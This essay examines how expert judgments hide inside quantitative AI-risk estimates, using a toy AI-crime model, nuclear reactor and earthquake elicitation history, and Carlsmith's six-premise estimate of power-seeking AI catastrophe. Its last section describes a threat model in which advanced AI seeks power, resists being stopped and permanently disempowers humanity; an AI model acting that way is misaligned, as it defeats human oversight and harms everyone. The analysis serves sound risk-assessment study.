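# Hidden expert judgments in quantitative arguments about AI risk

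## How a judgment comes to look like a calculated number

A quantitative argument about AI risk relies on numbers, such as the expected yearly damage from AI-assisted crime or the test result at which a company must add safeguards. Some of these numbers are measured or calculated from data. Others are reasonable values that someone picked to fill in a formula. Both kinds look the same on the page, so a reader in a hurry will mistake the picked values for findings.

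The problem is older than AI. In *Pay No Attention to the Model Behind the Curtain*, the Berkeley statistician Stark (2022) warned that a model can amount to a "mechanical amplification" of its builders' opinions, with examples from earthquakes, bird deaths at wind turbines and penalty cards in soccer. AI companies and legislators now act on numbers of this sort. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) compared the danger levels that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have published, and concluded that AI companies had set theirs ad hoc, with limited justification.

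### The vocabulary

A *judgment parameter* is a number that someone set by judgment rather than measured or computed from data, such as the 200 in "assume 200 groups would try this." It is a *hidden* judgment parameter if the author doesn't state it, or states it without saying that it is a judgment. A *structural assumption* is a choice about the form of a model, such as which steps it has, which curve it uses or which factors it treats as independent. For example, an analyst makes a structural assumption by multiplying two probabilities as if they were independent.

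A *capability threshold* is a level of AI ability at which a policy requires stronger safeguards or a halt. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's safety framework sets its threshold for cyberattacks at the point where a model gives enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Applying that rule requires deciding how much harm is severe, so the rule depends on a number that the company has not stated.

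*Uplift* is the increase in what people can do with an AI system over what they can do without it, often given as a ratio. If 10 of 100 novices finish a laboratory task unaided and 25 of 100 finish it with a chatbot, the uplift is 2.5. Even a well-measured uplift depends on someone's judgment about what "without it" means. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), most company frameworks compare a new model with existing AI systems, and many use this comparison instead of one with people who have no AI. If five successive models each make attackers 1.5 times as effective as the previous model did, no single release looks alarming, but attackers using the fifth are about 7.6 times as effective as they were at the start.

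A *base rate* is how often an event has happened in a chosen class of past cases. For example, three attacks of some type in thirty years give a base rate of one per decade. Choosing the class requires judgment, such as whether to count failed plots, and so does going from the rate to a forecast. Stark asks the reader to imagine a group of 100 people, one of whom will die next year. Most members would say that their own chance of dying is 1%. If instead one of the 100 is named Philip, the rate is still 1 in 100, but it would be silly to ask members the chance that they are Philip. A past rate supports a probability only if something like chance produced it, and the rate alone doesn't show whether that happened.

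The *break-even value* of a parameter is the value at which the conclusion or decision changes. British civil servants call it the switching value. In HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), an imaginary project with an initial investment of £2 million stays worthwhile until that investment reaches £2.58 million. A 30% overrun on the investment would therefore be enough to change the decision, but equipment costs could run 40% over in every year and still leave a net benefit of £432,000. *Sensitivity analysis* means changing a model's inputs or form to see how much the result changes. Its main use here is to find out which judgments are worth arguing about.

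### A toy model of annual harm

The following model is deliberately crude and every number in it is invented. Its four factors are those of Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, who work mostly at the risk-management group SaferAI and build much more elaborate versions:

annual harm = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success × uplift

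| Input | Value | Status and basis |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | 200 groups | Judged: an analyst's guess after reading police reports |
| Attempts per actor | 5 a year | Judged: the impression of two investigators |
| Chance of success | 2% | Measured: 20 successes in 1,000 logged attempts |
| Damage per success | $3 million | Measured: the average of past insurance claims |
| Uplift from AI | 2 | Judged: an extrapolation from a trial with novices |

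Without AI, the expected harm is 200 × 5 × 0.02 × $3 million, or $60 million a year. An uplift of 2 doubles that to $120 million. If a regulator tolerates up to $300 million a year, the break-even uplift is 5, so releasing the model appears to leave a comfortable margin.

Multiplying each of the first four inputs by 1.8 gives 360 groups instead of 200, nine attempts instead of five, a success rate of 3.6% and damage of $5.4 million. Reviewers probably wouldn't object to any one of those figures. Together they multiply the result by 1.8⁴, or about 10.5, which raises the annual harm to $1.26 billion. Dividing each input by 1.8 instead lowers it to $11 million. In the high case, the annual harm without any AI is $630 million, which already exceeds the regulator's limit, so the break-even uplift falls from 5 to below 1.

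The two measured inputs should get the same treatment. Logs may miss attempts that failed quietly, and insurance claims cover only people with insurance. Someone measured those quantities, but using them as the success rate and the damage for next year's attacks was a judgment.

### From single numbers to distributions

Four errors are unlikely to all go in the same direction, and analysts usually use *Monte Carlo simulation* to find out how far errors cancel. They replace each single number with a distribution, which describes how plausible each possible value is. A computer randomly draws one value for each input, calculates the harm, and repeats this thousands of times. The results form another distribution, which analysts can use to find an average, a range or the chance of passing some limit. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*,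 recommend the method for AI but describe its weakness as "garbage in, garbage out". If the input distributions are guesses, ten thousand draws will show very precisely what those guesses imply without making the guesses more accurate.

We can vary the toy model's four inputs while holding the uplift at 2. We draw each input from a lognormal distribution, which suits quantities that multiply, so that 90% of its draws fall within a factor of 1.8 of the value in the table. Then 90% of the results lie between $37 million and $389 million. About one run in ten exceeds the regulator's limit, and the average result is $155 million.

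That simulation draws each input independently of the others. If the same cautious analyst helped estimate all four and tends to guess low, the errors move together. In the extreme case of perfect correlation, 26% of the runs exceed the limit and the average rises to $333 million. The central value and range of each input are unchanged, but a regulator who compares the average with the limit would now have to reach the opposite decision.

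Engineers have faced this problem before. NUREG-1855, the US nuclear regulator's guidance on uncertainty in reactor risk models, says that when two or more probabilities are based on the same data, analysts must let their errors vary together. This correlation shifts the average, which many of the regulator's criteria apply to.

A reviewer also cannot count on finding a single bad input. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) reports that in SaferAI's full cybercrime model, which has the same four factors, all four contribute about equally to the spread in total risk.

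### Uncertain values and uncertain form

Whether errors move together is a question about the form of the model, and estimating the individual inputs more carefully will not answer it. The NRC distinguishes *parameter uncertainty*, doubt about the value of an input, from *model uncertainty*, which arises when there are several ways to represent something and none is clearly more correct. It adds *completeness uncertainty* for risks that the analysts left out. Touzet and colleagues similarly distinguish estimation error, which usually shrinks as data accumulate, from approximation error, which comes from the model's simplifications and remains however much data there is.

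The way a model combines probabilities can greatly change its result. Anterola and colleagues multiply the probabilities of an attack's successive phases, because every phase has to succeed. For the break-in itself, their general model lets either phishing or a software flaw suffice. If each of those routes had a 30% chance of working (an invented figure), independently of the other, an attacker who needed both would have a 9% chance of getting in. An attacker who needed only one would have a chance of 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%, which is almost six times as high.

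Analysts have good tools for handling uncertainty about a model's parameter values, but they mostly ignore uncertainty about its form. They could build several versions of the model and weight them by credibility, but according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), they typically choose just one. A Monte Carlo run on that version produces a range of results that doesn't account for the alternatives. The NRC also acknowledges that the two kinds of uncertainty are sometimes hard to separate, because changing a parameter can amount to a subtle change in the model's form.

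### Four ways to hide a judgment

Hiding need not be deliberate, and in the cases below it mostly was not.

False precision can make a judgment look like the result of counting. If the toy model had started with 187 groups instead of 200, the estimated harm would have been $112.2 million, and a reader might well have assumed that someone had a list of the groups. Converting units can have the same effect, even when nobody means to mislead. US aviation rules require that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours, a round number that people plainly chose. Murray and colleagues restate it as one catastrophic event every 114,155 aircraft years, which is a billion divided by the number of hours in a year. The arithmetic is correct, but the added digits come only from the length of a year. Stark uses the word "quantifauxcation" for the general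 habit of assigning a meaningless number and then concluding that it must mean something because it is a number.

*A fixed value among ranges.* When most inputs to a simulation have ranges, the output range seems to cover everything, and an input that stayed fixed is easy to miss. In 2025, the blogger and computational physicist titotal found this problem in the forecast behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of fast AI progress. *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* reports that the forecasters drew most parameters from distributions but fixed two in the simpler of their two models. The length of task that AI could handle started at exactly 15 minutes in every run, and in the accelerating version each doubling of that length took exactly 10% less time than the last. According to titotal, the 10% was among the most influential numbers in the model. The forecasters have since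 given it a range. The equivalent in the toy model is the uplift of 2. Letting it vary between 1 and 4 raises the chance of passing the limit only from 10% to 13%, but nobody could have known the effect was small without testing it.

A judgment can look like a calculated number when it comes with a citation to a source that measured a different quantity. Readers see from the footnote that the number has a source, and few check what the source measured. Stark gives the medical example of a claim that a treatment lowers mortality, based on evidence that it lowers blood pressure. The uplift in the toy model has the same defect, because it comes from a trial that tested novices, and the 200 groups may not be novices.

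Anterola and colleagues had to use similar substitutes, and they say so. They base the capability of AI attackers on tests of a 32-step attack in a simulated corporate network, and they warn that these tests do not directly estimate success in real crime. They put the current harm from cybercrime at $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. That figure includes spending on defense and leaves out stolen intellectual property, and the California statute they later use as a benchmark concerns damage from a single incident, not a yearly total. If someone deleted the caveats and kept the citations, the same calculation would look better supported than it is.

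*A choice in the code or the form.* Sometimes the judgment never appears in the text as a number that a reader could question. The *AI 2027* write-up showed a curve fitted to AI scores on a set of research-engineering tasks, apparently to find the date at which AI would match the best humans on them. When titotal read the code, he found no such fit. The forecasters had entered their own date ranges directly. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, said the curve had "informed" the ranges. titotal at first called the write-up false on this point. He withdrew the word after finding the ranges in one of its tables, but still thought that readers would get the wrong idea. That seems fair, because a reader had to compare a table, a graph and the source code to see how the ranges were set.

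Even people who read a model's code can miss the judgments built into its form. The toy model applies the uplift once, to the total, whereas Murray and colleagues ask experts how AI changes each factor separately. If "an uplift of 2" meant twice the actors, twice the attempts and twice the chance of success, harm would rise eightfold, to $480 million, and exceed the limit. El-Shanawany, a risk analyst at Imperial College London, writes that analysts in nuclear work tend to interpret their supporting studies pessimistically, and that these choices are "often hidden", for example in the definition of a safety system having worked. Hidden judgments can therefore make a risk look too large as well as too small.

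### Judgment where data are scarce

Risk estimates often can't rely on measured numbers alone. According to the US National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), statistics may exist for some parts of a problem while others need surrogate data, models or expert judgment. AI is an extreme case because few recorded harms can be traced to it and the systems change faster than studies of them appear, so estimating its risks requires judgment. The more careful teams use *structured expert elicitation*, a fixed and recorded procedure for getting numbers and their uncertainty from experts and combining them, but the results are still judgments.

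Stark would say that much of this judgment should never have been turned into a number. He argues that treating a considered opinion as a probability is like claiming that thinking hard about an object's weight is as good as putting it on a scale. This objection is hard to answer as a point about evidence, but it is a weaker argument against writing the number down. An analyst who calls uplift "significant" instead of giving a figure has still made a judgment, and one that is harder to check. Murray and colleagues point out that the next year's losses can clearly show that a forecast of a tenfold rise in damage was wrong, but can hardly do so for a forecast that damage will rise "significantly".

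Readers therefore need to be able to see the judgment and test it, and whether they can see it depends largely on how the numbers are labelled. Anterola and colleagues describe all their parameter values as priors that they set themselves for illustration, and add that their evidence is weakest on how much harm depends on the way a company releases a model. *Towards a Synthesis* describes a more systematic scheme, the NUSAP notation that Funtowicz and Ravetz proposed in 1990. It gives each number a unit, a spread, an assessment of its reliability and a "pedigree" that records what sort of process produced it. This notation would make clear that the toy model's 200 groups and its $3 million are different kinds of number.

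Testing is harder, and there is little evidence on how well reviewers do it. In a small experiment, Murray and colleagues sent one of their own cybersecurity experts twelve probabilities to review, after secretly falsifying three of them and the reasons given for those three. He objected to all three. This is weak evidence, because it involved only one expert and three false numbers, and a crude falsification is easier to catch than an honest mistake. But he could object only because he received each probability separately, with its reason written beside it.

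## Reactor and earthquake risk, where structured elicitation developed

Nuclear engineers were putting numbers on expert opinion decades before anyone did so for AI. In the early 1970s the US government wanted to know the probability of a core melt, an accident in which a reactor's fuel overheats and melts. No large commercial reactor had yet had one, and a few hundred reactor-years without a melt could only put an upper limit on the probability. The methods engineers developed in response are among those Touzet and colleagues want to adapt for AI. The early mistakes are unusually well documented because the regulator asked outsiders to look for them.

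### Event trees, fault trees and a square root

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400, lacked data on core melts, so it broke a core melt down into smaller failures, such as a stuck valve or a failed pump, for which somebody had records or experience.

An *event tree* starts with one mishap and traces what could follow. Suppose a coolant pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation (all figures here are invented). The emergency cooling then either works or fails, and each branch leads to further branches. A *fault tree* starts with a failure and works backward to its possible causes, joined by "and" or "or". If the cooling has two pumps and needs only one, it fails only if pump A *and* pump B fail. If each pump has a 1% chance of failing, both fail one time in 10,000, so a broken pipe leads to a meltdown once in 10 million years.

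That multiplication assumes the pumps fail independently. If one in ten pump failures has a cause that disables both pumps, such as a flood or a maintenance error, both fail about one time in 900, and the accident becomes about eleven times as likely. Engineers call such a shared failure a common-cause failure, and the WASH-1400 team had little data on how often it happens.

Its treatment of control rods, which shut a reactor down, shows how much the missing data mattered. To estimate the chance that three adjacent rods would all fail, the team started with a failure chance of 1 in 10,000 for a single rod. If rods fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 10⁻¹². If all three fail on 1% of the occasions when one does, it is 10⁻⁶. The team multiplied these two bounds and took the square root, which gave 10⁻⁹.

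In 1977 the NRC asked seven scientists and engineers, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) wrote in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that the arbitrariness of this calculation "boggles the mind". The square root makes sense only if the truth probably lies midway between the bounds on a logarithmic scale, and they considered the lower bound absurdly low. An ordinary average of the same two bounds is 5 × 10⁻⁷, 500 times as high.

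Operating experience offered a partial check. During a test at a US-designed reactor in Germany, operators had found that the shutdown system did not work. This was one failure in 659 reactor-years, and a broken system would go unnoticed for about two weeks before a monthly test revealed it. Together, these figures imply a failure chance of about 6 in 100,000 each time the system is needed, which is four or five times the WASH-1400 estimate.

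Lewis and colleagues called expert judgment necessary, and pointed out that racetrack betting odds are subjective probabilities that match the results remarkably well over time. They asked only that analysts clearly identify such numbers and state their limits. They also had little concern about the team's habit of fitting lognormal distributions to nearly all its data, which they thought would put the answers off by a factor of two or three at most. But the lognormal assumption changed the control-rod estimate by a factor of 500, because the team had only two guessed bounds for it and no data between them.

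WASH-1400 gave its results an uncertainty factor of 5 in each direction. Lewis and colleagues were sure this was too small but declined to offer a replacement. The WASH-1400 team had examined two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others without widening the uncertainty. The reviewers could not say whether the central estimate was too high or too low. The team had probably underestimated common-cause failures, but it had also not counted operators' ability to improvise, as they did during a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama.

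The industry's side partly agreed. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high and that its error bars, originally a factor of 5, were 13 times too small.

When the study came out, the NRC told the public that someone living near a plant had a one in five billion chance per year of fatal injury in a reactor accident. In January 1979 it withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable. Staff could still use the probabilities to compare designs, but not as the main basis for any regulatory decision. The commission nevertheless supported wider use of the method.

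Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and operators misread what was happening. WASH-1400's ranking of accidents turned out to be more useful than its overall risk estimate. The study had identified small leaks and human errors as important contributors to risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research priorities did not reflect this.

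### NUREG-1150 and formal elicitation

The NRC's next large risk study, NUREG-1150, covered five plants and appeared in draft in 1987 and in final form in 1990. It required probabilities for events such as a containment building failing during a core melt. *Expert opinion in risk analysis*, a paper on the study's method, explains that nobody had observed or tested many of these events enough to determine their probabilities, so specialists' knowledge was the best information available.

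Critics attacked the first draft's use of experts, and the team replaced it with a ten-step process. The team chose panels with deliberately diverse views and wrote out each question so that everyone answered the same one. It then trained the experts in probability, including exercises meant to counter overconfidence, and gave them time to do their own analyses. The experts presented these analyses to one another, but each gave the final numbers in a separate interview, where colleagues could not press for agreement. An expert could break a hard question into parts, and an analyst would combine the answers. The experts recorded their reasons and checked the write-up.

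The team then averaged the experts' distributions with equal weights. This preserved disagreement. If one expert thought a failure nearly certain and another thought it nearly impossible, the combined distribution covered both views. *Use of expert judgment in NUREG-1150* counts the process among the study's major contributions. That claim comes from people who helped run the process, but it seems right, because a reviewer could now find out who had supplied a number and why. However, the procedure did not test whether the experts were good at making such estimates.

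### Two earthquake studies that disagreed

Equal weighting caused trouble in the neighboring field of earthquake hazard analysis. In the 1980s two organizations estimated how often earthquakes would shake nuclear plants east of the Rocky Mountains, where large earthquakes are rare and scientists disagree about what causes them. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, working for the NRC, covered 69 sites and questioned individual experts about where earthquakes start and, separately, about how shaking weakens with distance. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the utilities' research body, put its earthquake scientists into teams, while its own analysts selected and weighted three models of ground motion.

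The studies ranked the sites in about the same order but gave different estimates of the size of the risk. A National Research Council panel reported that the mean yearly probabilities of strong shaking differed by orders of magnitude, with Livermore's consistently higher. The medians were closer, although Livermore's was still well above EPRI's at two of the three sites the panel plotted.

Wide uncertainty can make the means differ even where the medians agree. If the 5th and 95th percentiles of a lognormal distribution lie a factor of 5 below and above the median, the mean is 1.6 times the median. If the factor is 100, the mean is about 50 times the median. An expert who admits to knowing very little can therefore raise the mean risk a great deal without changing the median.

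*Seismic Hazard Position* (1992), part of a US Department of Energy standard, compares results for the Savannah River nuclear site with and without Livermore's fifth ground-motion expert. The department kept the expert in its draft guidelines because it considered a cautious bias acceptable until the two studies were reconciled. One objector to the draft estimated the expert's effect at 25 to 40% of the "pseudo-mean" ground acceleration that the guidelines used as a stopgap.

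The effect on probability is larger than that percentage, because stronger shaking is much rarer. If we assume that the yearly frequency falls with the square or the cube of the acceleration, an extra 25 to 40% of acceleration makes the frequency 1.6 to 2.7 times as high. This is a large effect for one expert out of five, but far short of orders of magnitude. The stopgap is also a different quantity from the Livermore mean, so this range is only a rough guide to how much the expert moved that mean.

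Livermore later traced the rest of the gap to the way it had asked its questions. Once it corrected for this, the differences between the means shrank to small factors. An early investigation had blamed technical differences, including the choice of ground-motion models and of the smallest earthquake to count, but the National Research Council panel observed that this didn't explain why competent people had chosen such different inputs. EPRI's narrower results were not necessarily better, because DOE warned that EPRI's method might understate the uncertainty in ground motion.

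### Three ways to average the same answers

An invented example shows how much the averaging rule can matter. Five experts estimate the yearly probability of an accident as 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻². The arithmetic mean adds the estimates and divides by five. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the fifth root, which is the same as averaging the exponents of 10. The median is the middle estimate.

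| Rule | All five experts | Without the highest |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 2.0 × 10⁻³ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Geometric mean | 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Median | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

The arithmetic mean is about 2,000 times the median, and nearly all of it comes from one person. Removing that person lowers the arithmetic mean by a factor of about 660 and the geometric mean by a factor of six, but does not change the median.

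None of the three is correct in every case. If each expert has an equal chance of being right, the arithmetic mean is the proper expected probability, and a regulator who ignores the fifth answer ignores a one-in-five chance of a serious danger. The geometric mean suits experts who are all estimating the same quantity with errors that multiply, but a single answer of zero reduces it to zero. The median is hard for one person to manipulate, but it would stay at 10⁻⁶ even if the two highest answers were both 10⁻².

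Choosing a rule is therefore a structural assumption, and readers can't see it when a report gives only "the experts' average". A table in a review of a later NRC elicitation shows how the arithmetic and geometric means diverge as one outlier moves away from the group. The same problem arises with expert forecasts of epidemics, where answers can also span orders of magnitude.

### The SSHAC guidance

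The NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, or SSHAC, in response to the earthquake dispute. Its chairman, Robert Budnitz, had belonged to the Lewis group. In *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997) concluded that seismic hazard studies disagreed mainly because of their procedures and only secondarily because of earth science.

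The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee defined four levels of study. At the first three, a technical integrator, who may be one analyst or a small team, is responsible for weighing the published work and expert opinion. At level 3, the integrator also brings experts together to discuss the issues. Level 4 adds a formal panel and a facilitator, and is for complex, disputed questions where the sponsor can afford it. A large study could cost a million dollars or more.

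The guidance also separates roles that earlier studies had mixed up. A proponent argues for one model, while an evaluator weighs all the credible models, including those of rivals. At level 4, each panel member first gives a personal evaluation and then, as an integrator, estimates the range of views the whole informed community would hold. Before finalizing their judgments, the members see how their inputs affect the calculated hazard. A member who chose two parameters separately may discover that together they imply an implausible rate of earthquakes.

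Budnitz and colleagues distinguish four kinds of agreement among panel members: on a single value, on a probability distribution, that a distribution represents the panel, and that it represents the wider community. They aim for the last, which they consider the easiest to reach and which does not require members to agree about the science. In their trial workshops, experts who would each have chosen a different ground-motion model assigned very similar weights when asked to weight all the models.

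This goal also gives the facilitator a way to handle outliers. Budnitz and colleagues describe an expert who was certain that earthquakes of the highest possible intensity could occur throughout the northwestern United States. On a panel of five, equal weighting would give that opinion one fifth of the total weight. They argue that it should get one hundredth if only one specialist in a hundred would share it.

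That change lowers the arithmetic mean of the five invented answers above from 2.0 × 10⁻³ to about 1.0 × 10⁻⁴. The outlier still dominates, because the other four answers alone average 3.0 × 10⁻⁶. The result also depends on a new judgment, the "one in a hundred", which the facilitator has to defend. A more basic problem is that an accurate summary of a scientific community's views will include whatever errors the community shares.

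SSHAC also wanted reviewers involved during a study, since a late review may find a fault in the procedure when repeating the interviews is too expensive. According to the NRC, analysts have used the process consistently since then. The commission's more general guide, *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (Xing and Morrow, 2024), covers technical questions beyond earthquakes.

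### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, instead tested the experts and gave more weight to those who did well. In his method, which he called the classical model, experts answer the real questions along with about ten or more *seed questions* from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each question, an expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. Over many questions, 5% of the true values should fall below the expert's 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th and 50th, 45% between the 50th and 95th, and 5% above the 95th.

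The *calibration score* measures how well the results fit that pattern. The analyst finds the share *s* of true values in each of the four intervals and compares it with the expected share *p*:

D = Σ s × ln(s / p)

A larger D means a worse fit. With N seed questions, 2ND approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom if the expert is well calibrated. The score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would get a 2ND at least as large as the one observed, so it ranges from near 0 for a very poor fit to 1 for a perfect fit.

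The *information score* rewards narrow ranges. The analyst sets a background range wide enough to hold all the experts' answers and spreads probability evenly over it, on a logarithmic scale where that suits the quantity. If *r* is the share of this background probability in each interval, the expert's information is Σ p × ln(p / r), averaged over the questions. With a range of 0 to 100, Expert A's answers of 20, 40 and 70 score 0.39, while Expert B's answers of 38, 40 and 42 score 2.58.

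The weight is the product of the two scores. If A and B have those information scores on average, ten seed questions might give the following result:

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True values in the four intervals | 0, 5, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Calibration | 0.68 | 0.0018 |
| Information | 0.39 | 2.58 |
| Product | 0.27 | 0.005 |
| Share of the weight | 98% | 2% |

B's ranges were far narrower, but six of the ten true values fell outside them, so B gets almost no weight. The full method also gives zero weight to anyone whose calibration is below a cut-off. The analyst picks the cut-off that makes the combined distribution score best on the seed questions. The final answer to each real question is a weighted arithmetic average of the experts' distributions.

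The seed questions are the weak point, because they help only if skill at answering them carries over to the questions of interest. Good seed questions are scarce for events that have never happened, and ten is a small number. Even a perfectly calibrated expert would score below 0.05 about one time in twenty, and would receive no weight if the cut-off were 0.05.

### Does performance weighting predict better?

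Performance weights almost always look better than equal weights on the seed questions used to set them. This is little evidence that they are better in general, because they were chosen to do well on those questions. A fair test needs questions that weren't used to set the weights, and the true answers to the questions the experts were brought in to assess seldom become known.

In 2008 Robert Clemen, a decision analyst at Duke University, tested performance weighting by removing one seed question at a time, recalculating the weights from the others and checking the prediction for the missing one. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Cooke replied that the test was biased against his method, because removing a question that an expert badly missed raises that expert's weight in the forecast for that same question. The objection is sound,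 but it doesn't establish how large the bias is.

Abigail Colson and Cooke ran a larger test in 2017 on 33 studies. They set the weights using 80% of each study's seed questions and tested them on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weighting scored higher on the product of calibration and information in 26 of the 33 studies. If the methods were equally good, the probability of a result at least this lopsided would be about 0.001.

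That is fairly strong evidence, even though the method's inventor helped to produce it. But performance weighting won because its distributions were narrower. On the held-out questions, it scored about twice as high as equal weighting on information but only about three quarters as high on calibration. Someone choosing between two research projects might accept that tradeoff, but a safety regulator could reasonably prefer equal weights, because a regulator has more to lose from a range that misses the truth than from one that is too wide.

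The NRC and the European Commission weighted experts' judgments equally in their joint study of reactor accident consequences in the 1990s because they wanted the stakeholder groups from which they had drawn the experts to count equally. Other procedures, such as the IDEA protocol, rely more on having experts discuss their first answers and then revise them.

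## Six probabilities multiplied into an estimate of AI catastrophe

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, broke an AI catastrophe into six steps. The reactor engineers had done much the same with a core melt, but nobody had records for any of Carlsmith's six steps. He gave each step a probability and multiplied them to get about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070.

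He calls the inputs subjective and unstable, so they are judgment parameters but not hidden ones. They become hidden when someone quotes the 5% estimate without the inputs.

### The six premises

The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking and political strategy. These systems make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to predict what they could do with more power. More power would help with almost any goal, so a system with the wrong goals might try to take power from people and resist attempts to stop it. An *existential catastrophe* is an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. Extinction is one example, and permanently losing control to machines could be another.

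Each probability below assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
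| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith based the first premise's probability on his own forecast of AI progress, informed by Open Philanthropy's research and expert opinion. He did not argue for the number in the report and invited readers to substitute their own. He assigned the 80% because he expected many useful tasks to need planning and an understanding of the world. The remaining 20% mainly covers the possibility that collections of specialized systems could do the same work.

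He supports the third premise by arguing that developers choose systems for how they behave in training, without directly controlling or understanding the systems' goals. He also gives reasons to doubt it: fifty years is a long time to make progress, training against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and tests should catch many problems before release. On the fourth, he expects careless developers to take risks and competitors to feel pressure to follow, but he also expects smaller failures to serve as warnings. On the fifth, he points out that $1 trillion in damage is only about six Hurricane Katrinas, very far from the end of human control. He writes that he hasn't thought very much about the 95% he gives the sixth.

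These are sensible reasons for thinking a premise more or less likely, but none of them explains why the third premise should be assigned 40% instead of 25% or 60%.

The $1 trillion threshold is a judgment too, and it affects how the probability divides between two premises. Carlsmith cites an estimate that Covid cost the United States $16 trillion. If he had used that figure as the threshold, the fourth premise would have been less likely and the fifth more likely, since a world that had already suffered that much damage would be closer to losing control. A consistent forecaster would get the same product with either threshold, but one who lowered the fourth probability without raising the fifth would get a smaller product.

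When Carlsmith entered low and high values for all the premises, the estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

Lowering the probability of almost any single premise could bring the total close to zero, but raising any one probability could not increase the total very much. The total would be 12.8% if either the third or the fifth premise were certain, and only 7.9% if the first were certain.

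In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. He could have reached 10% by raising the probability of only one premise, the third or the fifth, from 40% to 78%, or by raising each of the first five by about a seventh, for example from 65% to 74% or from 40% to 46%. The updated report does not give new probabilities for the premises, so readers cannot break down the new estimate as they could the old one.

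### The reviewers' totals

Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews of the draft from philosophers, AI safety researchers and others. The reviewers' overall estimates of the probability of catastrophe differed by a factor of nearly four million. The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest, 0.00002%, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave the highest, more than 77%.

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, a 2023 article from the MTAIR modelling project, puts the reviewers' median estimate at 9.15%. Its table gives no total for a few reviewers because they were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's way of dividing up the problem. The first premise was among those the reviewers disagreed about most, with answers spread almost evenly across the whole scale. Nearly all of them put the last premise close to 100%.

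Some of the disagreement may be about what the premises mean. Participants in an MTAIR workshop on its version of the model took the third premise to mean that at least one dangerous system exists. On that reading, other advanced systems might still be safe and could help people defend themselves. To estimate the probability of the fourth premise, a reviewer then has to average over worlds with good AI defenders, worlds with none, and worlds where an attack comes too fast for anyone to respond. Two reviewers who both write 65% may have pictured quite different futures.

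### Does adding steps lower the answer?

Carlsmith's answer might be low because he used six steps. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, calls this problem the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to give any step a very high probability, so every extra step lowers the product, even if it adds no real obstacle. Yudkowsky's example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him about even odds at each and arrived at roughly 2%. Trump's win doesn't prove the estimate wrong, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. But a candidate who has survived four such stages is probably stronger than he looked, so his odds at the fifth should be better than even.

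The size of the effect is easy to calculate. The geometric mean of Carlsmith's six probabilities is 61%. Suppose a forecaster gives every step 61% out of habit, however finely someone divides the story:

| Number of steps | Total at 61% each | Value per step that keeps the total at 5.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 23% | 37% |
| 6 | 5.1% | 61% |
| 12 | 0.26% | 78% |

The total changes by a factor of almost 90 although the forecaster has learned nothing new about AI. This is an extreme case, because real forecasters do adjust, but a commenter on *Reviews of "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?"* gives a milder one. If someone adds ten nearly irrelevant conditions, such as that no freak physics event has destroyed the universe, and out of caution gives each only 99%, the product falls by about a tenth. At 90% each, it would fall by almost two thirds.

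Carlsmith knew about the problem and tried a version with only three premises. He gave 65% to the systems being feasible, 35% to safe ones being much harder to build, and 20% to everything else the argument requires. The product is 4.6%, close to his original estimate. This is weak evidence that the number of premises didn't matter, because he already knew the answer from the longer version and, as he admits, had become used to thinking in six premises.

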